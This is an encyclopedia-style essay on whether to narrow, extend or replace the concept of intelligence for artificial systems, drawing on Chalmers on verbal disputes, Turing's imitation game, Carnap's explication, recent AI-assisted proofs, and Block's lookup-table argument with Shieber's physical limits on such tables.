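# Whether to Narrow, Extend or Replace the Concept of Intelligence for Artificial Systems

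## What it means to narrow, extend or replace the concept of intelligence

People use the word "intelligence" for a loose group of abilities, including learning, reasoning, using language and solving unfamiliar problems. For most of history, humans and some other animals were the only serious candidates for intelligence on Earth. Engineers have since built artificial systems (language models, game-playing programs, robots) that hold conversations, write software and prove theorems. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether to call these systems intelligent, often even when they agree about everything the systems do. In those cases, they disagree about the concept of intelligence itself. Some would narrow it to exclude artificial systems, some would extend it to include them, and others would replace it with a concept that fits both organisms and machines.

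### Words, concepts and four ways to change them

A word is a string of letters or sounds, and a concept is a way of sorting things that people use a word to express. People can easily keep a word while changing the concept it expresses. "Planet", for example, comes from a Greek word for a wanderer, which ancient astronomers applied to the Sun and the Moon as well as to Mars. Astronomers still use the word, but they no longer count the Sun or the Moon as planets.

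Philosophers describe a concept by its intension, the conditions a thing must meet to fall under it, and by its extension, the set of things that meet them. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union gave "planet" an explicit intension for the solar system. A planet must orbit the Sun, have enough mass to pull itself into a nearly round shape, and have cleared other bodies from the neighbourhood of its orbit. The extension has eight members, from Mercury to Neptune. Pluto meets the first two conditions but fails the third because it shares its region with many other bodies.

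People can share an intension and still disagree about the extension. In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers gives the example of people who argued over whether O. J. Simpson was a murderer. They meant the same thing by "murderer" but disagreed about what Simpson had done. Some arguments about artificial systems have this form. If two people agree that intelligence requires an internal model of the world but disagree about whether a certain program has one, they need to look inside the program rather than work on the concept.

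Narrowing a concept means adding a condition so that it applies to fewer things. Astronomers narrowed "planet" when they required a planet to have cleared its orbit. Those who want to narrow intelligence add a condition, such as understanding or being alive, that they think artificial systems do not meet.

Extending a concept means dropping or loosening one of its conditions. Without the rule that a planet must have cleared its orbit, Pluto would be a planet again, but so would Ceres and Eris, which are also round. Extensions often admit more than people expected. In 1979 the computer scientist John McCarthy loosened "belief" so far that even a thermostat could have beliefs. Frasca-Spada, in *Stream-of-consciousness thoughts on language and AI*, treats this as an early case of AI researchers giving technical meanings to ordinary mental words, and blames such shifts for some of the confusion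 in debates about AI.

Replacing a concept means giving it up for some purpose and using another one. A scientist who studies how large bodies become round may prefer "planetary-mass object" to "planet", because it also covers big moons, while schoolteachers can still use "planet". Similarly, psychologists could keep using the concept of intelligence to compare people while engineers describe machines in other terms.

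A fourth move is splitting, which divides one concept into two or more. The astronomers also did some of this when they put Pluto in a new category, "dwarf planet". Someone could split intelligence into reliable success at varied tasks and success that comes from understanding, and a given system might have one without the other. People would then have to decide which of the new concepts keeps the word "intelligence", and they may well argue harder over that than over the definitions.

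All four moves belong to conceptual engineering, which Chalmers, in *What is Conceptual Engineering and What Should It Be?*, defines as the design, implementation and evaluation of concepts. (Explication, Rudolf Carnap's term for substituting a more exact concept for an inexact one, is an older, related idea.) Chalmers includes both repairing old concepts and designing new ones, and notes that either can be done with the old word or a different one. The word a writer uses is therefore a poor guide to which move they have made. A writer who attaches a wholly new concept to the word "intelligence" has replaced the concept, even if the change looks like a small adjustment.

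Technology can create the need for such work. Liu Chuang and Liu Sijia, in *Conceptual Engineering*, argue that constant interaction between people and machines has made both the intension and the extension of "intelligence" hard to fix. They propose working out what the concept reasonably means in each field of use and joining the results by family resemblance, that is, by overlapping similarities with no single feature common to all. Hopster and Löhr (2023) distinguish adapting a concept so that it keeps serving its old function under new conditions from improving it. Stokhof (2025), in *On Travelling Concepts*, examines concepts that move from one domain to another, using "understanding" in generative AI as an example, and defends a pluralist view as an alternative to conceptual engineering.

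### When a dispute is only about the word

This dispute is sometimes only about labels, and Chalmers offers a way to tell when it is. In William James's classic example, a man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree stays between them. The man goes round the squirrel if that means being north, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it. Everyone agrees on where the man and the squirrel were at each moment, so once they distinguish the two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

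Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when the parties disagree about what an expression means and their apparent disagreement about the world arises wholly from that. To test for this, he proposes the method of elimination, in which the parties stop using the disputed word and try to state what they still disagree about.

Suppose one person calls a chess program intelligent and another denies it. They agree that it beats every human player by searching enormous numbers of positions, that it can do nothing else, and that it feels nothing. If they stop using the word "intelligent", they may find nothing left to disagree about, in which case their dispute was verbal. But they may find that one of them expects the same method to work in business negotiations and the other does not. In that case they disagreed about what the method can do, and arguing over whether the program was "intelligent" obscured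 this.

For questions of the form "What is X?", Chalmers uses a version of the method he calls the subscript gambit. It splits the term as a diagnostic tool, giving each party's definition its own label, say intelligence-1 for success across many tasks and intelligence-2 for success through understanding. The parties then look for disagreements they can state with the new labels. They might differ over whether a doctor's judgement requires intelligence-2 or whether intelligence-1 is enough.

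The method may not work for words that express concepts so basic that nobody can restate a disagreement without them. Chalmers suggests that speakers of a language whose only moral word was "good" would be in that position. "Intelligence" is probably not such a word, since the parties can use related words such as "learning", "planning", "memory" and "skill". But if they restate their dispute in terms of consciousness, they may be close to the point where restating stops helping.

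A verbal dispute can still matter, although the usual view, as *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* (Cohnitz, 2020) describes it, is that a merely verbal dispute should be declared over. Chalmers points to laws and contracts, where the outcome depends on what falls under a word, and to words such as "torture", which express a judgement. "Intelligent" also expresses a judgement, though a milder one, because people tend to trust what they call intelligent.

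People can also disagree about what a concept should do, even when they agree on the facts about a system and the present meaning of the word. Two astronomers who agree on every fact about Pluto, and on how people have used "planet", can still disagree about whether science would do better with a concept that includes it. Arguments for narrowing, extending or replacing the concept of intelligence are mostly of this kind. Some answers are better than others, because a concept can serve a purpose well or badly.

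### Turing's substitution

One of the earliest attempts to change the question, and the best known, came from the British mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he replaced "Can machines think?" with a question about a game. He argued that if ordinary usage fixed the meanings of "machine" and "think", the original question would have to be answered by a Gallup poll, which he thought absurd. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to cause a wrong answer. A machine then takes the man's part. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as when the man played.

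Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think, which he called "too meaningless to deserve discussion", with one that an experiment could answer. But he remained concerned with the original question. He granted that opinions would differ about whether the substitution was appropriate, and he answered a long list of objections to thinking machines. He also predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to contradict them, which means they would have extended the old concept. He would have had little reason to care about this if he had simply dropped the concept of thinking.

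Turing recognized that a machine might lose the imitation game even if it does something that deserves to be called thinking, because its thinking could be very different from a person's. He called this objection very strong, but replied that it need not trouble anyone if a machine can in fact play the game well. His reply covers only machines that succeed. Losing the game does not show that a machine isn't thinking, so playing it well is at best a sufficient condition for thinking.

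Miłkowski (2022), in *Turing's Conceptual Engineering*, reads Turing's 1950 paper as conceptual engineering, half a century before the term existed. On this reading, Turing partly replaces the concept of thinking with a sharpened concept of intelligence, and the test is meant to persuade readers, not to define intelligence. Miłkowski calls the test an "intuition pump", Daniel Dennett's phrase for a thought experiment built to draw out an intuitive judgement. A reader who can imagine a machine holding its own in open conversation has already granted that machine intelligence is conceivable, even if no machine ever takes the test. In the 1930s Turing had given the informal idea of computation an exact mathematical definition, but he never did the same for intelligence. In Miłkowski's view, the test served only to make further work on a mechanical theory of intelligence respectable. Turing's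 friend Robin Gandy similarly said that Turing meant the paper less as a contribution to philosophy than as "propaganda", a remark Jack Copeland quotes in an introduction to the paper.

Miłkowski ran language software over about 185,000 words of Turing's writings to see which terms occur in similar contexts. "Intelligence" appeared near "learning" and "memory", in fairly technical use, while Turing used "mind" loosely. Miłkowski infers that Turing preferred "intelligence" to "mind" because it had fewer philosophical associations, which made its use easier to revise. The evidence is thin, as Miłkowski concedes, because the corpus is small. "Definition" was also close to "test", which gives some support to the rival reading, held by many, that Turing's game was a definition.

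A rival reading starts from Turing's comment that intelligence is an "emotional" concept. Wheeler's *Deceptive Appearances* (2020) discusses Diane Proudfoot's proposal that, for Turing, whether something is intelligent depends partly on how observers respond to it. Turing wrote that one person might see intelligence in an object where another, who had found out the rules of its behaviour, would not. If he was right, fewer machines can count as intelligent over time because people get used to them, even if the machines don't change. The remark "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet", which makes the same point, is credited to the computer scientist Larry Tesler.

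Miłkowski calls Turing's project a partial success. Ludwig Wittgenstein had compared the claim that a machine thinks to asking whether the number 3 has a colour. Few English speakers now find talk of intelligent machines nonsensical, though many find it false.

### The Dartmouth proposal

Five years after Turing's paper, McCarthy, Minsky and two colleagues (1955) named the new field in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*. They proposed a two-month study by ten men, based on the conjecture that people can in principle describe "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted machines that use language, form abstractions, improve themselves and solve "kinds of problems now reserved for humans".

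Language Log's *The history of "artificial intelligence"* notes scattered older uses of the phrase. McCarthy later gave a rather unphilosophical reason for choosing it, which was to escape association with cybernetics, the rival study of feedback and control (quoted in Willison, 2024, *It's OK to call it Artificial Intelligence*).

The proposal does not define intelligence. It leaves open whether simulating a feature of intelligence amounts to having it, so a critic can accept the whole conjecture and still deny that any machine is intelligent. The phrase "now reserved for humans" also sets a standard that changes as machines improve. Once a machine solves a problem, that problem is no longer reserved for humans, and anyone who treated the reservation as the mark of intelligence needs a different one.

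### What performance can and cannot settle

By December 2026 few intellectual problems look reserved in that sense. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and wrote out its results in full in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof (the blog Computational Complexity, 2026). On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof, 17 million lines long in Lean, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers. He had found it working with Claude, the company's language model (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independently written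 checkers had accepted it (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

None of this has ended the argument over intelligence. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) accepts the result and calls it amazing, but denies that it shows that artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people across all kinds of tasks, has arrived. Marcus stresses that Alpöge guided the work for months. He adds that fields such as medicine have no counterpart to Lean and its large library of checked mathematics. He compares the proof to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, which did not carry over to much else.

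Much of this dispute would remain even if nobody used the word "intelligence". We would still need to know how much the human contributed, and whether the same methods would work where no program can check the answer. These are questions of fact, and more evidence about performance will help to answer them. Other doubts are harder to settle with such evidence. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discusses why artificial systems do not "think" or "reason" as humans do. This objection concerns the process behind the answers, and many different processes could produce a correct proof.

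Mathematics now has a similar dispute over the word "proof". In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede propose that a proof must be shareable, intelligible and a source of insight for human beings, and conclude that the recent AI proofs do not qualify. Their proposal does not dispute the computer checks, but it narrows the concept of proof by adding a condition that 17 million lines of code do not meet.

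The condition is reasonable, since mathematicians do want to understand why a theorem holds. But the code may soon meet it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a 265-page draft written with the help of three AI systems, is meant to explain the argument to human readers, though it still leaves thirteen steps as unproved hypotheses. If someone completes the draft, the argument will count as a proof even under the narrowed concept. A condition added to the concept of intelligence because today's AI systems fail it may likewise exclude them only temporarily.

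## What a concept of intelligence must do to be useful

It is easy to invent a condition for intelligence that excludes today's artificial systems, or one that admits them. To choose between such conditions, we need to know what makes one concept better than another. The usual starting point is the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), which sets out a general method for deciding what a word like "probability" should mean before building a theory of probability.

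### Carnap's method

Explication replaces an inexact concept, the explicandum, with a more exact one, the explicatum. Because the explicandum is inexact, nobody can prove that the explicatum matches it. Carnap therefore thought we should ask whether an explicatum is satisfactory, and whether it is more satisfactory than its rivals, rather than whether it is correct.

He wanted people to clarify the old concept first. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication*, this involves separating a word's meanings, giving examples and counterexamples, and naming synonyms. Someone explicating "intelligence" would set aside the kind that spies gather, just as someone explicating "true" would set aside the carpenter's use of the word.

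The new concept then has to meet four requirements to a sufficient degree:

- Similarity: people can use the new concept in most of the cases where they used the old one, though Carnap allowed "considerable differences".
- Exactness: the new concept has explicit rules of use, which connect it to other scientific concepts.
- Fruitfulness: the new concept lets people formulate many general statements, such as laws of nature.
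- Simplicity: the new concept is as simple as the other three requirements allow.

Carnap illustrated the trade-off between similarity and fruitfulness with the concept of fish. "Fish" once meant roughly any animal that lives in water, including whales. Zoologists found that these animals have little else in common, but that the cold-blooded vertebrates among them that have gills throughout life share many other properties. Carnap called this narrower concept "Piscis". A zoologist can infer much more about an animal from knowing that it belongs to Piscis than from knowing only that it lives in water.

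Zoologists narrowed the concept of fish by looking for the grouping that supported the most generalizations. This excluded whales, though that had not been the aim. Justus (2011) points out in *Carnap on concept determination* that biologists now exclude mammals mainly because of their ancestry.

Temperature shows what exactness can add to a concept. Carnap distinguished concepts that classify ("hot"), concepts that compare ("warmer") and concepts that assign a number ("temperature"). A room may feel colder to someone who has just left a hot bath even though the thermometer has not moved. Carnap wrote that in such cases we have become used to following the scientific concept rather than the older one. "Intelligent", "more intelligent" and "an IQ of 120" form a similar series, but few people trust an IQ score over their own judgement in the same way.

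Carnap found that the word "probability" covered two concepts. In *Statistical and Inductive Probability* (1955), he remarked that nearly every scientist would say the word had only one scientific meaning, but that they gave two different answers when asked to state it. One is relative frequency in the long run, such as how often a die lands on six over many throws. The other is the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis, such as how strongly the geological record supports the view that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs. Long-run frequency doesn't apply to that case because the dinosaurs died out only once.

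Carnap kept both concepts of probability and numbered them, much as Chalmers's subscript gambit does. He also held that no broader concept could include both, as Chen (2026) recounts in *On the universal definition of intelligence*. People who had attacked each other's definitions of probability had often been defining different things. The same may be true of people who define intelligence by success and those who define it by understanding.

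### Applying the requirements to intelligence

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Pei Wang applies Carnap's requirements to intelligence. He distinguishes a dictionary definition, which reports how people use a word, from a working definition, which a researcher adopts as a goal. A dictionary definition of AI as whatever AI researchers do won't help anyone decide what to build.

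For Wang, similarity requires a definition of intelligence to apply to ordinary human beings, since otherwise it would be about something else. It should not be a definition that only humans could meet, because that would make "intelligence" and "human intelligence" the same concept. It should also exclude things that hardly anyone calls intelligent, such as a program that sorts a list, but it can ignore some common uses, such as the commercial habit of calling a product intelligent when it is merely better.

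In Wang's view, an exact definition of intelligence cannot use "mind", "thinking" or "consciousness" without first defining those words, which is no easier. Anyone who narrows intelligence by requiring understanding must likewise define understanding. For Wang, a fruitful definition helps engineers decide which features of human intelligence they need to reproduce and which they can leave out. Simplicity matters because a simple concept is easier to use.

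Wang concludes that intelligence is adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources, but grants that the requirements often conflict and that researchers weight them subjectively. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang, suggests giving success at tasks a slightly larger role in the definition, partly to match how people talk about animals and human experts. Wang also appeals to common usage, so both sides can argue from the requirements without settling their disagreement.

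Chen applies the requirements more specifically, to comparisons between people and artificial systems. On this view, "more intelligent" should mean the same thing whether we are comparing two people or two programs. That makes exactness harder to achieve, because every word in the definition must also mean the same thing for people and programs. "Memory" fails this test, because an engineer can add to a computer a kind of memory that nobody can add to a person.

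To check whether a definition of intelligence is fruitful, Chen asks whether researchers can test for intelligence in that sense with reasonable resources, and whether systems that do better on the test also tend to do better in similar situations outside it.

One definition Chen examines, defended by the psychologist Edwin Boring, is that intelligence is what IQ tests measure. This definition has been very useful when applied to people. Those who do well on one part of an IQ test tend to do well on the others, and scores correlate with achievement at school. Boring knew that the definition was narrow and accepted this limitation.

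Defining intelligence as a test score has several drawbacks. Animals, infants and people who cannot communicate with the examiner have no score, and it would be wrong to rank them all below everyone who has one. Average scores have also risen by roughly 5 to 25 points per generation, a trend called the Flynn effect, and many scholars doubt that intelligence has grown that fast. The definition is also less simple than it looks, because each score combines several subtests and depends on how other people performed.

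IQ tests raise further problems when applied to artificial systems. Researchers have built programs specifically to solve IQ-test problems, and a language model's training data may include similar questions. A high score is evidence of a person's wider ability because psychologists have found that test scores correlate with other abilities in people, but the same correlations may not hold among machines. A separate IQ test for machines would avoid some of these problems, but a score of 130 would then mean different things for a person and a program, so the scores could not be compared.

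A concept needs more than a numerical measure to be fruitful. Carnap mentioned psychological quantities that researchers had defined by exact tests and later discarded because they found no laws connecting the results with anything else. The same could happen to a benchmark for artificial systems. Chen favours a definition based on prediction combined with the ability to benefit from those predictions.

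### Five conditions for a shared concept

Chen wants a concept for comparing people with machines, while the philosopher Dimitri Coelho Mollo wants one that psychologists, students of animal behaviour and AI researchers can all use. In *Intelligent Behaviour* (2022), he argues that the concept of intelligence can still be useful if it meets five conditions, though he admits that a century of disagreement about it makes dropping it attractive.

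The first requirement is that a definition be species-neutral, meaning that it should not favour one species from the outset. Researchers have often treated abilities that seemed unique to humans, such as playing chess or understanding language, as the criterion of intelligence. If we judge an octopus by that standard, we learn much more about how closely it resembles a human than about how it meets its own needs with its own body.

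A useful concept of intelligence is also origin-neutral, meaning that it does not depend on how a system came to exist. Because engineers design machines and natural selection shaped animals, the two may have very different abilities and goals. A definition modeled on living things could lead researchers to overlook forms of intelligence that only machines have.

Multiple realisability is the possibility that different mechanisms produce the same capacity. Brains and computer chips might both produce intelligence, as might programs organized in different ways. The definition should therefore not require one mechanism in advance. Coelho Mollo is less committed to this condition than to the others, because research may yet show that intelligence depends on one kind of internal organization.

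To be epistemically distinctive, the concept of intelligence must add something to scientific explanations that neighbouring concepts do not. It should pick out phenomena that need their own theories and experiments. Intelligence can meet this requirement without being a natural kind, a grouping that exists in nature regardless of our interests.

Finally, a definition must be responsive to scientific practice, building on how scientists already use the concept. It should take their definitions into account but can't simply combine them, because they contradict each other.

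Two of these conditions resemble Carnap's. Responsiveness is a kind of similarity, with scientists rather than the general public as the reference group, and distinctiveness is part of what makes a concept fruitful. The neutrality conditions are new and follow from the aim of finding a concept that several sciences can share, so someone without that aim has less reason to accept them.

Origin-neutrality rules out making life part of the definition of intelligence. A critic who thinks that only living things can be intelligent may object that this decides the question in advance, but evidence could still support the critic's view. If researchers found that only living things can behave in the ways that count as intelligent, they could deny that any machine is intelligent and still meet the condition.

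### When the conditions conflict

Each neutrality condition removes a reason for excluding something, so together they tend to widen the concept. Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, shows how far this can go. Ng says a definition should be operational, so that people can test for intelligence by observing what a system produces; falsifiable, so that measurements can separate intelligent systems from unintelligent ones; and generalizable, so that it applies to humans, machines and natural systems without taking humans as the standard.

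Ng then defines intelligence as the ability, given examples of a concept, to produce further examples of it. A program that sees drawings in a certain style and produces more of them is intelligent with respect to that style. Ng accepts that the definition also covers a company that keeps releasing products under the same brand identity and a species that produces new generations of offspring, and it would seem to cover a photocopier as well.

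Even if the definition meets all three criteria, as Ng argues, the criteria are too weak because none of them corresponds to similarity or distinctiveness. Biologists already have the concept of reproduction, and they learn nothing new about rabbits from being told that breeding is a form of intelligence.

Wang raises a similar problem for the view that all problem-solving takes intelligence. On that view, AI would be the same as automation, and Wang asks why we would then need a new concept. A concept wide enough to be fair to every candidate can fail to distinguish intelligent systems from other systems.

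Coelho Mollo resists this pull by using distinctiveness to compare intelligence with cognition and rationality. Cognition is the broadest of the three, covering the internal processes that inform behaviour, including automatic and innate ones. Many cognitive scientists think these processes are computations over representations, which are internal states that stand for things outside the system. Others identify cognition with the processes by which living things maintain themselves, in which case even bacteria have it. Rationality is more demanding because it requires meeting some standard of good reasoning or optimal choice, but a system can meet such a standard in a single domain. Deep Blue chose winning chess moves rationally, but it was not intelligent on Coelho Mollo's account, which requires behaviour that is general, flexible, goal-directed and adaptive.

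Some researchers prefer a liberal view on which nearly all organisms and artificial systems are intelligent, most only slightly. Coelho Mollo replies that calling bacteria slightly intelligent adds little to calling them cognitive. If supporters of the liberal view then add distinctions to separate bacteria from apes, they will have reintroduced the stricter concept under another name.

This argument works better for bacteria than for machines. If cognition is the self-maintenance of living things, a simple program has none, so calling it slightly intelligent would not be another way of saying that it has cognition. The liberal view may still be a bad one for the reason Wang gives, but whether it is redundant for machines depends on which account of cognition is right.

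Fruitfulness creates a different tension, because it pulls the concept away from ordinary use. Zoologists, for example, had to stop calling whales fish. Chen gives the example of defining intelligence as the speed at which a system solves a thousand equations, which is simple and exact but has very little to do with what we mean by the word. If this measure also predicted performance in medicine, law and engineering, scientists might want it anyway. They would then have to decide how much similarity to ordinary use to give up, and Carnap set no exact limit on that.

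### Does a changed concept change the subject?

The British philosopher P. F. Strawson thought Carnap had given up too much. In a 1963 essay, he argued that exact scientific concepts cannot solve philosophical problems about everyday ones. Offering them for that purpose, he wrote, is "to change the subject", like giving a physiology textbook to someone who says with a sigh that he wishes he understood the human heart.

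In *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, Pinder (2017) argues that Strawson meant more than this famous phrase suggests. Strawson held that the concepts we use depend on our purposes, and that everyday language serves many purposes that science does not, such as pleading in court and judging people's characters. He thought that philosophical puzzles arise from these everyday uses, and that to solve one, we have to find the mistake in the reasoning and explain why the reasoning seemed right.

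Someone may believe that proving a hard theorem takes intelligence, that a computer has proved one, that the computer did only arithmetic, and that no amount of arithmetic adds up to intelligence. These beliefs cannot all be true. Redefining intelligence as a score on some test would let us say whether the computer is intelligent in the new sense, but the person still wouldn't know which of the original beliefs was false or why it was convincing.

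Justus defends explication by separating the task of describing our concepts from that of improving them. Strawson's method relies on intuitions about how we use words, which are good evidence of what people currently mean but much weaker evidence of what they ought to mean, partly because intuitions differ between philosophers and between cultures. If the aim is a concept that is more useful for research, departing from the old meaning is not in itself a reason to reject the new one.

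Justus also notes that Carnap's method begins with the kind of clarification Strawson wanted. Carnap thought this step alone might clear up some philosophical confusions. He did not require anyone to give up the old concept. In Pinder's example, a physicist who has replaced "warmer" with "temperature" at work can still use "warmer" to compare the potatoes and the carrots at dinner.

The American philosopher W. V. Quine thought that a new concept should do the jobs that made the old one worth having, but need not resemble it in other ways. His example was the mathematical idea of an ordered pair, such as a pair of map coordinates. Mathematicians need only one thing from ordered pairs: if (x, y) equals (z, w), then x equals z and y equals w. Any definition that guarantees this will do, even one that identifies pairs with strange-looking sets, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains.

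Quine's approach answers the objection well when a concept serves one clear purpose, but we use the concept of intelligence to predict who will cope with an unfamiliar task, to explain why someone succeeded, and to decide whose advice to trust. A new concept might serve the first purpose better than the old one and the third worse. Pinder argues that the existing replies do not defeat Strawson's full objection, which seems right for puzzles like the one about the theorem. An explicatum may help us state such a puzzle, but we also have to show how it relates to the beliefs that caused the puzzle.

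The objection is weaker for scientific purposes, although it does point to a common mistake. Suppose a company defines intelligence as success on a set of tests, finds that its program passes, and announces that the program is intelligent. Listeners who have the old concept in mind may conclude that they can rely on the program's judgement in situations the tests did not cover. The company was free to define a new concept, but it changed the subject when it used the old word to report the result without warning listeners that the meaning was different.

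### Useful for which purpose?

If concepts depend on purposes, there may be no single best concept of intelligence. Justus uses an example from ecology, the stability of natural communities, to show that one concept can have two good explications.

The first explication comes from the mathematics of dynamic systems. A community of species at equilibrium is stable if, for any distance ε, however small, there is a distance δ such that the community stays within ε of the equilibrium after any disturbance that moves it by less than δ. The ecologist David Tilman proposed the second, which measures stability as the average total biomass of the species over some period, divided by the standard deviation of that total. A community that fluctuates less has a higher score.

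The first definition connects stability to a powerful body of theory, but it is extremely hard to test in the field because ecologists would have to watch a community indefinitely, and new disturbances would keep interrupting them. They can calculate Tilman's number from ordinary measurements, but it leaves out how a community responds to disturbance, which Justus considers essential to stability. Ecologists therefore have good reason to choose the first definition for modeling and the second for fieldwork.

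Definitions of AI differ in a similar way. Wang sorts them by what a machine must share with a human: the structure of the brain, outward behaviour, the ability to solve certain problems, particular functions such as learning and planning, or a general principle of rational action. Requiring a machine to copy the brain is like requiring an aircraft to fly like a bird, which is a possible goal but a different one from flying. Progress towards one goal need not be progress towards another. A neuroscientist may want a machine that works like a brain, while a hospital buying software will care more about which problems it can solve.

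A concept of intelligence can also be useful for measurement but not for explanation. To measure intelligence, researchers have to rank systems reliably, which they can do even if nobody knows what produces the differences. But a concept that groups together systems that succeed for unrelated reasons may do little to explain why any of them succeeds.

In law, it matters a great deal that the concept is exact about borderline cases, because a company must be able to work out in advance whether a statute covers its product. It hardly matters to a court whether the concept leads to new scientific laws.

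Deciding which systems deserve moral concern may require a concept other than intelligence. Ng describes a simple program that solves calculus problems better than most people, and notes that few would call it conscious. By Ng's definition, the program is highly intelligent within that domain. But to learn whether switching it off could harm it, we would ask whether it can suffer, and its calculus results would be very little evidence about that.

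Some concepts still serve a given purpose better than others. For comparing people with machines, for example, IQ scores have faults that do not depend on anyone's taste. The choice of purpose is harder to defend in the same way. Stokhof asks what gives conceptual engineers the authority to say which concepts are better, and whether philosophers have any special claim to it. A definition that suits AI companies may not suit the people whose work their systems evaluate.

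Using a separate concept for each purpose creates its own problem if all of them keep the same name. Chen points out that computer scientists already use "complexity" both for the time or space an algorithm needs and for the number of layers in a neural network. Specialists can usually tell which meaning a colleague intends. But when the word "intelligence" moves from laboratories to courts and newspapers, people are less likely to notice that its meaning has changed.

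### A checklist for proposals

Any proposal to narrow, extend or replace the concept of intelligence should have good answers to these questions:

1. What is the concept for, and who needs it?
2. Does it fit most of the clear cases, such as a quick-witted person and a program that only sorts lists? If it doesn't, what do we gain in return?
3. Would people who disagree about AI reach the same verdict when they apply it to the same system?
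4. If we know that a system falls under the concept, what else can we predict or explain about it?
5. Does it exclude any species, origin or mechanism by definition, and if so, what evidence supports the exclusion?
6. What does it add to concepts we already have, such as cognition, rationality and automation?
7. Do its supporters keep to the new meaning when they draw conclusions, or do they slip back into the old one?

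## Narrowing the concept to systems that understand or are alive

People who want the concept of intelligence to exclude artificial systems usually add one of two conditions. Some require that the right kind of inner process produce a system's behaviour, so that a system that only seems to understand does not count. Others require that the system be alive. (There are further candidates, such as awareness of what one knows or efficient learning, and the philosopher Luciano Floridi denies intelligence to AI altogether while granting it agency.)

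### A machine that looks up every reply

The best-known argument that intelligence requires inner processes of a certain kind comes from the philosopher Ned Block. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), he set out to refute the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. He first made that view as strong as he could by assuming that "sensible" could be defined without circularity, and by speaking of a capacity rather than actual behaviour, so that paralysed people and clever people who play dumb still count as intelligent.

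Block then asked readers to consider every conversation that two parties could type in an hour. The number is finite because English has a finite number of words and people type at a limited speed. A large team of programmers picks out the conversations in which the second party always replies sensibly, perhaps by asking what Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would have typed, and stores them all in a machine. When a judge types sentence A, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with A and types its second sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, the machine finds a conversation that begins with A, B and C and types the fourth sentence, and so on until the hour is up.

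This machine can reply sensibly to anything, so it is intelligent according to the definition. Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because if it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. He concluded that two systems could behave identically in every possible situation even though only one is intelligent. Whether behaviour is intelligent therefore depends partly on how the system produces it, a view Block called psychologism.

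Block used the story of Jones to answer the objection that he had given "intelligent" a new meaning. Jones plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves and playing them against the other. Spectators who learn this stop thinking of Jones as a genius, and they don't need a new concept to do so. If Block is right, the condition was always part of the ordinary concept, and the people who defined intelligence by behaviour alone had extended it.

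The condition also allows for minds very different from ours. Block imagined Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy, but whose minds work very differently from ours. He thought it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent. His condition rules out some processes without requiring any particular one, so it is compatible with multiple realisability. It doesn't rule out machines either. If engineers give a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, its intelligence is its own, just as children's intelligence does not belong to the parents who raised them.

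The computer scientist Drew McDermott objects that programmers need not write the table. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013), he supposes that cognitive science one day produces a program that models a human mind. Another program could then convert it into a table that gives the same replies, much as software engineers speed up a program by computing some of its results in advance. Nobody would have thought of the puns in that table. McDermott argues that we should grant the table whatever mental states we would grant the original program, and that the table looks stupid only because we concentrate on the simple look-up step and ignore the enormous table.

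This is a good reply to the claim that all the machine's intelligence belongs to its programmers. But Block also called the machine unintelligent because its processing is so elementary, and said it would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by cosmic accident. In McDermott's version, any thinking seems to have happened while the table was being built. Similarly, someone who reads out an answer they worked out last week isn't reasoning about the question now, though they did then.

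### What follows from the size of the table

Suppose the judge may type 100 words, drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000. Each of the 100 places can hold any of the 10,000 words, so there are 10,000^100, or 10^400, possible inputs. The table needs a reply to every one of them just to handle the judge's opening remark. Most of these inputs are gibberish, but the table still needs replies to them because the judge is free to type anything.

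Block's own estimate counted only sentences that make sense. The psychologist George Miller had estimated that there are about 10^30 grammatical 20-word sentences, and Block assumed, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10^15 of these make sense. That allows 10^1500 different conversations of 100 such sentences, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is about 10^80.

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007) asked how long a conversation the largest possible table could cover. Every additional bit of conversation doubles the size of the table, so a table of N bits can cover a conversation of only about log₂ N bits. Shieber assumed that a bit could occupy the smallest volume that physics allows and calculated that the universe would hold fewer than 10^200 bits. A table that big could cover about 670 bits of conversation. English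 carries roughly five bits per word, because much of it is predictable, so 670 bits is about 140 words, which people can say in less than a minute.

Even this limit was too high, because the machine also has to fetch its replies in time, and no signal travels faster than light. Shieber (2014) took this into account in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* and lowered the limit to about 27 seconds. For a machine with a radius of one mile and a more realistic storage density of one terabit per cubic centimetre, the limit was less than six seconds.

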